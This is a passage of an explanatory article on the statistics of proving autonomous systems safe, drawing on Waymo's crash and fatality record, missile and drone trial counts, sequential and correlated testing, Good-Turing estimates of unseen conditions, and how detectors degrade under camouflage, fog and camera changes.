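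The method also assumes that crashes are near misses that went slightly further. That is reasonable for a car that brakes a little late, but if a car fails to detect a pedestrian at all, its sensors may record an uneventful drive until the collision. None of the methods in the review could fully replace road testing.

### 271 million miles without a driver

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. About 92 million of these were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

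| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

Three serious crashes are a small sample, but the gap between Waymo's rate and the human rate is too large to be luck. Even the 95 percent upper confidence bound on Waymo's rate, 7.8 crashes divided by the distance driven, is about 0.029 serious crashes per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human rate.

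The comparison could still be unfair. Waymo adjusts the human injury figure upward on the assumption that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the difference would shrink from 82 to about 74 percent. Waymo does not adjust the figure for serious crashes, so the 95 percent does not depend on that assumption. The company also weights the human rates by where its cars drive, but lacks the data to adjust for time of day.

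Other evidence supports this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo had nine insurance claims for property damage and two for injuries over 25.3 million miles. These claim rates were 88 and 92 percent lower than those for human-driven cars in the same areas, and 86 and 90 percent lower than those for recent models with modern safety features. Researchers at an institute funded by American insurers also found fewer crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. They first had to remove hundreds of redundant records and adjust for scrapes that driverless car companies report but most drivers would not.

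### What can be said about deaths

Waymo has not passed Kalra and Paddock's test. Its 271 million miles are very close to the required 275 million, but the test allows no deaths, and *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), an article by a Texas injury lawyer, lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars.

- In San Francisco in January 2025, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind in a multi-car collision, which NBC Bay Area also reported.
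- In Tempe, near Phoenix, in September 2025, a motorcycle struck the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, according to the company, and a second vehicle then hit the rider.
- In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man, who was thrown into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

Reyes stresses that no one has established that a Waymo caused any of these deaths, and that the accounts are not final findings of fault. The 271 million miles don't include the Dallas crash, which happened after June and in a city they don't cover. Waymo counts fatal crashes as serious, so the other two crashes may be two of the three in the table.

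Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles. The upper bound at 95 percent confidence is about 2.3, roughly twice the national death rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. If we leave out both crashes because other drivers may have been to blame, the bound falls to 1.1, almost exactly the national rate. But then we would also have to leave blameless drivers' crashes out of the human figure, which would lower it.

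The national rate is also a poor benchmark for these cars because it includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. It also measures deaths per mile, whereas Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles of driving but one crashed car per 100 miles. A fair human figure for involvement in fatal crashes could therefore be well above the rate of fatal crashes. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not yet driven enough miles to detect a significant difference.

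Jang puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so the fleet added about 100 million in six months. Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would have taken four and a half years to drive that far. Because Waymo's fleet has already had two fatal crashes, it would need about 580 million miles in all to bring the upper bound on its fatality rate down to the national rate of 1.09. It could reach that total by the end of 2027 if it kept adding miles at the same pace and had no more fatal crashes.

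This speed does not refute Kalra and Paddock, who asked whether test driving could establish a car's safety before companies deployed it widely. Waymo collected most of its evidence by running a taxi service. Strigini compares this with airliners. Most large airliners have turned out to be very safe, but regulators certifying a new type still have to decide whether it will be one of the exceptions.

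### Which software the miles describe

Waymo pools miles from every software release, and the newest releases account for a growing share. The company argues that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for each to compare, and that researchers similarly pool different manufacturers' systems when they study automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for finding out whether the whole program has reduced crashes, but it doesn't separately measure the safety of the current release, which is the one passengers ride with.

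*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes a software fault that could make Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses. The fault affected versions from August 20, 2025, up to the November 5 release. It caused no collisions, so crash statistics would not have revealed it. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, according to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, which is investigating a series of such incidents in Austin. One of them took place on January 12, 2026, two months after the November release.

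Two later recalls involved less common conditions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from May, describes cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a June letter, covers up to 3,871 vehicles. Such conditions, like fresh snow for the drone, barely affect a fleet's average.

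The affected school-bus software was in use for 11 weeks, or about 43 million miles at the fleet's pace in early 2026. If we discarded all earlier miles, that distance without a serious crash would put the rate of such crashes at no more than about a third of the human benchmark. The same distance without a death would only put the death rate below about 7 per 100 million miles, more than six times the national figure. The fleet can therefore gather enough evidence on serious injuries before the software changes, at least if versions stay in use for a few months, but not enough on deaths.

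Jang treats each software release as an abrupt change in risk and estimates crash rates by city and version, using 648 crashes between June 2025 and April 2026. Even a city's total was often too small to give a reliable estimate by itself. To estimate Austin's crash rate, a standard insurance calculation gave the city's own record a weight of only 12 percent and the average of all four cities 88 percent. Phoenix's record, with over six times the mileage, got 46 percent. Without local data, Jang's model gave Miami a range of 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles.

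Updates also tend to improve a fleet. When one car reveals a fault, engineers can correct it in every car, or take them all off the road until a correction is ready. Zhao and colleagues fitted growth models to 528 occasions over 51 months when a Waymo test car had to hand control to its human driver. After correcting the models for their past errors, they estimated a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles until the next handover. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but, like Littlewood, do not trust them to show that the latest version of a safety-critical system is safe.

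Some earlier evidence may still apply after a software update. If engineers retrain the driving software but leave the simple system that stops the car unchanged, they can argue that the car's overall safety has changed little. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation. New driving software makes different mistakes, so the stopping system has to handle different emergencies.

The miles also come from a limited range of conditions, which Waymo has widened gradually. The five areas get little snow, and the company does not yet have enough freeway miles for a separate comparison. Even within this range, risk varies greatly from place to place. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix.

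### What a weapon has to do without

A military can also use conservative Bayesian inference if it has design evidence to start from. For a car, much of that evidence could come from a simple system that stops it safely. A simple monitor could keep the commander's drone inside its search area and end the mission on time, but it could not tell a launcher from a tractor, because that takes the same kind of image recognition that might have failed.

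When a Waymo car's software can't interpret its surroundings with confidence, it can also request more information from a remote worker. The company's record therefore partly reflects human help, which a drone can't get once it has lost its communications link.

Testers can use more common errors to estimate how often the drone would attack a tractor by mistake. In trials, they can log every time its software gives a tractor a high score as a possible launcher, even if the drone doesn't attack. They would still need to know how often such an error leads to an attack, and that could change with each version of the software.

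The biggest difference is that operators can learn more from a taxi fleet's failures after deployment than from a drone's. The fleet makes millions of ordinary trips, and its sensors record what happens when one goes wrong. A drone that explodes with its communications link cut leaves no such record. If it hits a tractor by mistake, its operators may never find out, and in that case they can't count the failure or correct the software for the next flight.

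## What a weapon's trials can bound

Most of the evidence about a one-way drone, which destroys itself when it attacks, has to come from trials before fielding. Testers count those trials in engagements rather than hours or miles, because a missile or one-way drone attacks once and either succeeds or fails.

If a weapon succeeds in each engagement with probability R, and engagements are independent, it succeeds in all of n engagements with probability R^n. For a claim at 95 percent confidence, testers set R^n equal to 0.05, which gives

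n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

rounded up to a whole trial. This is the pass/fail counterpart of the rule of three.

| Reliability to be shown (95% confidence) | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Run backwards, the formula gives the reliability that a clean series supports, which is 0.05^(1/n). Ten flawless shots support 74 percent.

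### How many shots weapons get

The Small Diameter Bomb II is a glide bomb whose seeker can follow moving vehicles in bad weather. Unlike the commander's drone, it needs targeting data from people, but its seeker does a similar job. According to DOT&E's *SDB II*, the Air Force released 59 of these bombs from F-15E jets between June 2018 and May 2019. DOT&E counted 45 successes, 9 failures and 5 unscored "no tests". The bomb worked in 83 percent of the 54 scored drops, and at 95 percent confidence its reliability was at least 73 percent.

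The program's scoring board had counted 11 failures. DOT&E excluded two of them because a ground controller's system, of a type not issued to any unit, had sent the bombs faulty guidance. Counting those two lowers the bound to 70 percent. Excluding them is reasonable for judging the bomb alone, but a commander also depends on the people and equipment that send it information.

Three of the nine failures came from problems with the seeker or its algorithms, two from cryptographic software and four from hardware. The program put fixes for most of them into the next software release, so the results of the 54 drops apply to a version that it was already replacing. DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb (SDB) II* later judged the trials adequate except for cybersecurity, and the Air Force authorized fielding on the F-15E in September 2020.

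Cruise missiles get fewer shots. In fiscal years 2011 and 2012 the Air Force fired 16 of the long-range JASSM-ER, and DOT&E recorded that all 16 destroyed their targets. The manufacturer counted 20 successes in 21 flights for the missile's initial operational test, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JASSM-ER Completes Initial Operational Flight Testing*. For the original JASSM, DOT&E estimated a reliability of 60 percent in the fifth production lot, against a requirement of 80 percent. After modifications, 15 missiles from the seventh lot worked and one failed. (A seventeenth never left the aircraft, which had malfunctioned.)

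The last column below applies the pass/fail calculation to these counts.

| Weapon | Successes in scored trials | Observed reliability | Reliability supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Diameter Bomb II | 45 of 54 | 83% | 73% |
| JASSM, lot 7 | 15 of 16 | 94% | 74% |
| JASSM-ER, operational test | 20 of 21 | 95% | 79% |
| JASSM-ER, fiscal 2011–12 | 16 of 16 | 100% | 83% |

None of them reaches 90 percent. The seventh JASSM lot looks far better than its requirement, but 16 trials are too few to rule out that it falls short. The lots also show that trial results apply only to the missiles as built at the time. Similarly, the Air Force certified the first Small Diameter Bomb for combat in August 2006 but suspended flights with it that October because of component failures that had not appeared earlier (DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb (SDB) Increment I*).

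Recent programs provide no more test data. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes an extended-range artillery rocket whose original test plan had 14 rockets. If all 14 had worked, they would have supported a reliability of at least 81 percent. But a proximity sensor kept failing, and DOT&E found the testing so far insufficient to assess the rocket "with statistical confidence". For a new air-defense launcher, a simulation failed to fly the missile in most of the planned engagements. That left DOT&E with two live shots to judge effectiveness, which would support a success rate of at least 22 percent if both succeeded.

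Programs supplement their few shots with cheaper tests. Aircraft carried the Small Diameter Bomb II's seeker on more than 2,260 target runs without releasing a bomb, and the seeker operated for 483 hours without a failure. Yet seeker or algorithm problems spoiled three of the 54 scored drops. The flights tested the seeker's sensors, but not the whole sequence from release to impact.

Small drones get more trials, but these are divided among designs and missions. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, is buying one-way attack drones through competitions called Gauntlets. In the qualifying round for the second Gauntlet, 49 companies entered 79 designs and brought 20 drones each, according to the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026). That is about 12 drones per design, enough to support a reliability of at least 78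 percent if all of them worked. Entrants in the main event had to bring 120 drones each, enough to support at least 97.5 percent if every drone flew a comparable mission without failing. But the missions varied, and the purpose was to rank vendors. Officials described the first Gauntlet's scores, which led to orders for about 30,000 drones, as a "snapshot" of performance in set missions (DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program* (2026)).

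### Missed targets and wrong targets

A single reliability figure combines failures of very different severity. A commander may accept a drone that misses one launcher in ten, because a second drone can try again. If the two fail independently, both miss only 1 percent of the time. Launching another drone can't undo an attack on friendly troops or a family on a tractor, and even a rate of one in a thousand may be too high for such attacks.

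Showing a miss rate below 10 percent takes 29 flawless trials. Showing a wrong-attack rate below 0.1 percent takes 2,995, and showing one below 0.01 percent takes nearly 30,000. A test series sized for the first claim provides almost no evidence for the other two.

Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, explain why weapon testers have little practice with the second kind of claim. A rifle's safety certification covers whether it will explode in the user's face, but not whether the user will shoot a civilian. Armies deal with that risk by selecting and training soldiers. An autonomous weapon's design has to prevent such shootings, so someone has to produce evidence that it does. Program managers usually track identified risks with probabilities of around 5 percent. Tate and Sparrow argue that managers will now need evidence that unidentified catastrophic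 risks are extremely rare.

Testers need fewer flights if they stage the dangerous situation. Suppose a vehicle that the drone should spare comes into view on one mission in ten. A wrong-attack rate of 0.1 percent per mission then corresponds to 1 percent per encounter. If testers put a tractor or a friendly truck in front of the drone on every flight, they need 299 flawless flights instead of 2,995. This reduction depends on the one-in-ten figure and on the staged vehicles being as confusing to the drone as real ones.

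Testers also have to fix the drone's settings before the trials. The drone dives when an image match scores above a set threshold. With a higher threshold, it attacks fewer tractors but misses more launchers. Measuring a low miss rate at one threshold and a low wrong-attack rate at another doesn't show that the commander can launch a drone with both.

### Choosing conditions with care

The tests of the 59 glide bombs had to cover three modes of attack, and only eight drops used laser guidance. All eight hit very close to the laser spot, but eight hits alone support a reliability of only 69 percent. Dividing the drops further by weather, terrain or type of target leaves fewer in each group.

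Design of experiments, the branch of statistics that deals with this problem, combines conditions so that each trial provides information about several at once. Suppose the drone's testers care about four things: whether the link is cut, whether the sun is low, whether the launcher is under netting, and whether the ground is bare or wooded. Two options for each make 16 combinations. Flying every combination twice takes 32 flights, 16 with netting and 16 without. The same 32 flights also split evenly for the sun, the link and the ground. Changing one thing at a time from a common baseline would take 80 flights for comparisons of the same size, and it would miss a weakness that appears only when netting and low sun coincide.

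Testers can go further and fly only eight well-chosen combinations out of the 16, with each condition still appearing in half of them. However, they can then no longer distinguish some joint effects. For example, a problem with netting in low sun might look the same in the data as a problem with a cut link over woodland. Testers also learn more from each flight if they measure how far away the drone recognizes a launcher, rather than only whether it does.

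*How Much Testing is Enough?* (Wojton, Avery and Simpson, 2019), a review for the Institute for Defense Analyses, credits these methods with large gains since the Pentagon's test office began promoting them in 2009. In one case, engineers measured how missiles vibrate on different versions and mounting points of the F-35 fighter, and the contractor's chief engineer estimated that this saved $15 million. Before 2009, testers often sized reliability tests by the rule of three, mostly without understanding the risks. A single failure in such a test lowers the confidence from 95 to 80 percent.

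The method is good at finding large effects. With 16 flights on each side and a success rate of about 80 percent, chance alone can produce a difference of 28 percentage points. A flaw that causes one wrong attack in a thousand would almost certainly not show up.

It also relies on conditions that autonomous systems tend not to meet. Tate and Sparrow list four: testers must know which factors matter, there must not be too many of them, performance must change smoothly between the tested points, and testers must know in advance where it might change sharply instead. Car tires meet these conditions, because engineers understand the physics of grip and can infer how a tire behaves on a damp road from tests on dry and wet ones. There is no comparable theory for image-recognition software. The drone may recognize a launcher at noon and at dusk but fail to recognize it at four o'clock. Wojton and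 colleagues rated progress since 1994 as "minimal" on the question of how much testing AI and autonomous systems need.

### Deciding as results come in

Testers can also reduce the number of trials by checking the results after each one. In the sequential test that Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, they keep a running score of how much better one hypothesis explains the results than another. Suppose a good drone fails 1 percent of the time and a bad one 10 percent. Each success multiplies the score in favor of "good" by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and each failure divides it by 10. The testers accept the drone when the score reaches 19 and reject it when the score falls to 1/19, which keeps the chances of accepting a bad drone and of rejecting a good one at about 5 percent each.

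A drone that never fails passes after 31 flights. One failure raises that to 57. Two failures in the first 19 flights lead to rejection. On average, the trial takes about 39 flights for a good drone and about 24 for a bad one. A fixed plan with equally small risks of a wrong decision would schedule 61 flights and allow two failures. The testers set the rules for continuing before the trial, and the error rates account for those rules, unlike when testers extend a test because they dislike the result.

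Sequential testing saves the most trials on drones that are clearly bad, and it keeps good ones from being rejected over a single mishap. It doesn't reduce the minimum number of trials in the first table. Claiming 99.9 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence still takes 2,995 clean trials, however often the testers check the results.

In some sequential designs, the conditions of the next trial can also depend on earlier results. Wojton and colleagues mention one that adjusts the speed of each shot to find the speed at which a bullet penetrates armor half the time. This works because the shots cluster around that speed, but they therefore provide much less information about the speed at which one bullet in a thousand gets through.

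Testers can also pool results from different stages of a program. Freeman and Kerr (2023), in *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)*, describe Bayesian methods for combining contractor, developmental and operational tests with simulation. The gain can be small. In an earlier series of Small Diameter Bomb II shots, 25 of 31 succeeded (DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb (SDB) II*). Adding those 31 shots to the 54 later drops raises the reliability the tests support from 73 to only 74 percent, and this assumes that the improved software is as reliable as the old.

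### Twenty drones in one sortie

If a brigade launches 20 identical drones on each of 50 sorties, the 1,000 drone flights are not independent trials. All 20 drones on a sortie carry the same software and meet the same light, weather and decoys, so whatever fools one is likely to fool others.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation ρ between the outcomes of two drones on the same sortie. For m independent drones with failure probability p, the variance of the number of failures is mp(1 − p). Correlation adds a term for each pair, which brings the total to mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The estimated failure rate is then only as precise as it would be with fewer independent trials:

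effective trials = total flights / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 20 drones per sortie and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, and 1,000 flights are worth about 95.

| Correlation within a sortie | What 1,000 flights are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 840 |
| 0.1 | 345 |
| 0.5 | 95 |
| 1 | 50 |

A correlation of 0.5 is strong. If drones fail 1 percent of the time on average, a correlation that high means that when one drone fails, any other on that sortie has about an even chance of failing too. But even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice, reduces the evidence by almost two-thirds.

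If all 1,000 flights succeed, treating them as independent supports a failure rate below 0.3 percent, while treating them as 95 independent trials supports a rate below about 3 percent. The second figure is approximate because the exact bound depends on how failures cluster, which can't be estimated from a series without failures. Counting sorties is more cautious. Fifty sorties without a failure show, at 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 6 percent of sorties would contain any failure. The failure rate for individual drones can't be higher than that, however strongly failures within a sortie are correlated, provided the sorties are independent of each other.

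Correlation also makes it less useful to send a second drone after a miss. With a miss rate of 10 percent and a correlation of 0.5, both drones miss 5.5 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. Correlation doesn't change the average number of wrong attacks, but it makes many at once more likely. If 20 drones each have an independent 1 percent chance of mistaking a convoy for launchers, a sortie will usually produce no wrong attacks or one. If the drones always make this mistake together, all 20 will attack the convoy in one sortie out of a hundred.

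Failures may be even more correlated among drones that share information, since one drone's error can become another's input. The Army's air-launched drones were meant to work in swarms and redistribute tasks when one was lost. The Army canceled their operational demonstration, planned for 2024, because the technology was immature. In July 2025, DOT&E stopped overseeing the program after the Army moved it to an urgent acquisition track.

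### Cheap drones in large numbers

The War Department wants more than 200,000 "lethal, artificial intelligence-enabled drones" by 2027. It has not said how many will select their own targets. If 200,000 drones did, and each had a 0.1 percent chance of attacking the wrong thing, launching them all would produce an average of about 200 wrong attacks. At 0.01 percent, the average would be about 20. Correlation between the drones' errors wouldn't change these averages, but it could concentrate the wrong attacks in a few days.

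After n clean trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the expected number of failures in a fleet of N drones is about 3N/n. Getting that bound below one for a fleet of 200,000 would take about 600,000 clean trials, three times the number of drones in the fleet. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the second Gauntlet's winners. A run of 120 clean flights can rule out only failure rates above about 2.5 percent, and at that rate about 1,500 of those drones would fail.

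Low drone prices, however, make much larger trials affordable than any missile program could consider. The War Department is paying about $5,000 per drone and aims to pay $3,000. At those prices, the 2,995 drones needed to support a claim of 99.9 percent reliability would cost between $9 million and $15 million, in a program with a budget of $1.1 billion. Testers who can recover some of the drones would pay less. The program runs in six-month cycles, and testers could complete the series in one cycle by making 24 flights each working day.

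Large samples like these would help most with ordinary, frequent failures, such as motors that don't start, warheads that don't detonate, and software that misses launchers in plain view. They would also let the military check each production lot. Destroying 59 drones from each delivery costs less than $300,000 and, if they all work, supports 95 percent reliability for that lot. Such a test would catch a drop like the one in JASSM's fifth lot.

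Cheap drones help less with testing for wrong attacks. Testers must stage thousands of encounters with civilian and friendly vehicles, vary them enough to keep them independent, and judge what the drone did in each. The cost of the range time and staff doesn't fall with the price of a drone. Also, 3,000 flights over one range in one season would give a precise failure rate only for that range and season.

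## Conditions the test sample does not contain

Three thousand flights without a failure over one range support a failure rate below 0.1 percent on that range. Suppose the drone is then used at the front, where it encounters a tractor with a welded cage on 2 percent of missions and attacks half of those tractors. It would wrongly attack a tractor on about 1 percent of missions, ten times the upper bound from the trials. Another 27,000 flights without a failure over the same range would lower that bound to 0.01 percent, but the drone would still wrongly attack a tractor on about 1 percent of missions at the front.

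More flights would eventually include a rare condition such as fresh snow, but not a novel one such as the cages. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists among its main challenges that components whose workings testers can't inspect have "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

### Estimating what is still unseen

Testers can estimate how often they would meet something new if they simply carried on as before. Suppose an aircraft carries the drone's camera over the front for 10,000 hours, and the staff log the kind of scene it meets in each hour. Most kinds turn up many times, but 40 turn up exactly once. The chance that the next hour brings a kind not yet in the log is then roughly 40 divided by 10,000, or 0.4 percent. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan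 Turing's:

chance of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds seen once / number of observations

The estimate works because each hour in the log can be treated as a new hour and compared with the other 9,999. For 40 of the 10,000 hours, no other hour is of the same kind, so each of those 40 would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest of the log. A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n hours with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n and summing over all kinds gives Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the average probability of meeting a kind that did not occur in n − 1 hours.

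In a log like this one, the estimate is typically off by about a tenth of a percentage point, but the error can be larger when much is still unseen. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the mean squared error is at worst about 0.62/n, which means a typical error of 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 hours.

Ecologists use the formula to judge how many species they have missed, and Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, proposed using it to decide when to stop testing a program. If no test has failed, the formula also gives an upper limit on the chance that the next test will fail, because a failure would be a new kind of result. But the rule of three usually gives a lower limit. If the drone's software had made no mistake in those 10,000 hours, the rule would put its error rate below 0.03 percent.

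Good–Turing is more useful when a system has failed and engineers have dealt with each kind of failure they saw. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that lets testers check the result after every trial and stop when it is low enough. The researchers tried it on records of AI agents writing software, where up to a fifth of the sessions contained a failure, and sorted the failures into 538 kinds. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 percent. Thirty sessions would have been enough if none had contained a failure, but that is very unlikely with agents that fail this often.

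### When the estimate goes wrong

The calculation assumes that the next hour will come from the same mix of conditions as the test hours. If the farmers weld their cages in hour 10,001, the 0.4 percent gives no information about how often the drone will encounter the cages.

Li and colleagues show how to correct for a known change in conditions. If snow is ten times as common in testing as in use, testers can count each snow flight as a tenth of a flight. This works only if they know how often each condition occurs in use and have tested in all of them. The tests included no flight with a caged tractor, so reweighting cannot account for that case. Li and colleagues also point out that if the chance of failure could change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, the problem would be "hopeless", since past results would carry no information about future ones.

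The estimate can also be far too low when successive observations resemble each other. If the same weather lasts for days, an hourly log will contain hardly any weather seen for only one hour, even if many kinds of weather have yet to appear. *Just Wing It* (2024) gives an extreme example in which conditions change on average once in 100 observations and the number of possible conditions is huge. The estimate then averages at most 1 percent, even when nearly all the conditions are still unseen. Counting separate spells of weather would be safer than counting hours, but it leaves a much smaller sample.

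Someone also has to decide what counts as a kind. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. The recordings fell into 14 kinds when sorted by activity alone, 44 when the tilt of the sensor was added, and 78 when the intensity of movement was added too. With a still finer division, about 95 percent of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples. The drone's staff face the same choice. If they log a caged tractor as "tractor", they will record nothing new, but if they also separate vehicles by light, angle and background, they will record a new kind almost every hour. Both logs would be correct, so an estimate of what is unseen means little without the list of kinds used to make it.

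### Fixing surprises one at a time

Developers usually fix each surprise after it occurs, but this may achieve little. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) gives the example of a driverless car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. That rate could come from 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, or from 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. In the second case, fixing one kind would barely lower the overall rate.

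A billion miles of testing produces about 1,000 surprises in both cases. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, engineers see each kind about ten times and can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, engineers see only 1 percent of them, and after they fix every kind they have seen, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles. Koopman calculated the billion-mile results, and the other rows below follow from the same assumptions.

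| Test miles, with every surprise fixed | Miles between surprises (100 kinds) | Miles between surprises (100,000 kinds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 100 million | 2.7 million | 1.001 million |
| 1 billion | Probably no surprises left | 1.01 million |
| 100 billion | Probably no surprises left | 2.7 million |

A distribution has a heavy tail when very many rare events add up to a substantial risk. Testers can get some idea of whether they face one by checking how many kinds of surprise appear only once in their log. If a log held 1,000 surprises from a billion miles, drawn from 100 equally common kinds, hardly any kind would appear only once. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 would, and by the Good–Turing estimate the next surprise would have a 99 percent chance of being a new kind.

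The example is invented, and Koopman's next slide has a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". Waymo's low rate of serious crashes is evidence that the tail on city streets is not heavy enough to make driverless cars worse than people, at least with remote workers to help. But the company's recalls over floods and construction zones show that its cars still encounter surprises. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* argues that many of these surprises are new combinations of familiar things. A car should treat a stop sign differently when a construction worker is holding the pole than when a pedestrian is leaning on it, though any decent set of training data includes each of these elements. Retraining may not fix a known weakness. Koopman cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 about a school district that tried without success to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school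 buses.

The arithmetic also holds only if each fix removes just one kind of surprise. If a single fix removed 1,000 related kinds, the car with 100,000 kinds would improve as fast as the car with 100. Koopman agreed in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalizing from observed surprises to whole classes of them would help. How much it helps depends on how well the software generalizes, which is an empirical question.

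### An enemy who chooses the conditions

In war, how often a condition occurs depends on how badly the weapon handles it, because the enemy will try to create conditions that make the weapon fail. This differs from driving, where unusual road conditions do not become more common when a car handles them badly.

Suppose launcher crews can hide under netting or behind smoke. (The figures are again invented.)

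| What the crew does | Drone's miss rate | Share of launchers during trials | Share after crews adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 90% | 20% |
| Smoke | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Netting | 60% | 5% | 70% |
| **Overall miss rate** | | **8%** | **46%** |

Crews can adapt this way just by noticing that launchers under netting tend to survive, even if they don't understand the drone's software. An enemy who captures a drone can learn faster by testing disguises against it.

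If engineers cut the miss rate under netting to 10 percent, the overall rate falls from 8 to under 6 percent on the trial profile and from 46 to 11 percent at the front. If the crews then switch to smoke, so that smoke and netting trade places in the last column, the rate at the front climbs back to 23 percent. Fixing a weakness that the enemy exploits therefore helps more than one would expect from the trials, but part of the gain lasts only until the enemy finds another weakness. A cautious planner would consider the miss rate in the worst condition the enemy can easily create, as well as the average rate.

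This has limits, because crews can't make it snow and a launcher under netting may take longer to fire. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes computer-optimized vehicle patterns meant to defeat detection software. The patterns worked less well in fog, in rain and in very bright or dim light, and their effect varied a lot from one detector to another.

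The Pentagon's guidebook recommends adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail. This is a good way to find weaknesses before the enemy does. But if a test team fools the drone in three of 50 attempts, that 6 percent does not estimate how often the enemy will succeed.

### Camouflage, fog and a different camera

Recent experiments give some idea of how far performance can fall when conditions change. The one closest to the commander's problem is from the Dutch research organization TNO. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds each vehicle, outlines it accurately and names its type correctly.

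The detector scored 86.6 on ordinary photographs of seven of the types and 56.8 on 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles of the same types. Its score was lowest for foliage (54.1), followed by netting (60.4) and multispectral camouflage (75.4), which is meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Most of the vehicles were close to the camera and plainly visible. The detector mainly had difficulty telling similar types apart, which a weapon with orders to attack only one model of launcher must be able to do.

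Fog can cause a steeper drop in detection performance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) added ten levels of artificial fog to videos of flying drones. The detector's score fell by 96 percent between clear air and the thickest fog, with most of the loss in light to moderate fog. The result of a single test in fog could therefore vary widely with the fog's thickness. The figures probably overstate the loss, because the artificial fog was thickest at the center of the picture, where most of the drones were.

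Changing the camera can lower a detector's score even when the scene stays the same. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) at the German Aerospace Center used footage of the same flights from two thermal cameras. They scored detectors with a more lenient version of the same measure. On the first camera's footage, a detector trained on that camera scored 69.0, while one trained on the second camera scored only 45.9. On the second camera's footage, the detector trained on the first camera scored 61.4, almost as high as the 62.5 scored by the one trained on the second. An engineer who ran only the second test might conclude that the cameras were interchangeable.

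For a weapon, it matters whether such changes cause missed targets or false ones. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) reports that simulated bad weather mostly made detectors miss drones, without causing more false alarms, which would be the less dangerous kind of failure. But in the German tests, the share of false detections could rise from 3 percent to 76 percent when a detector was given footage from an unfamiliar source. So a weapon that picks out no more false targets in fog might still do so after a change of camera or theater.

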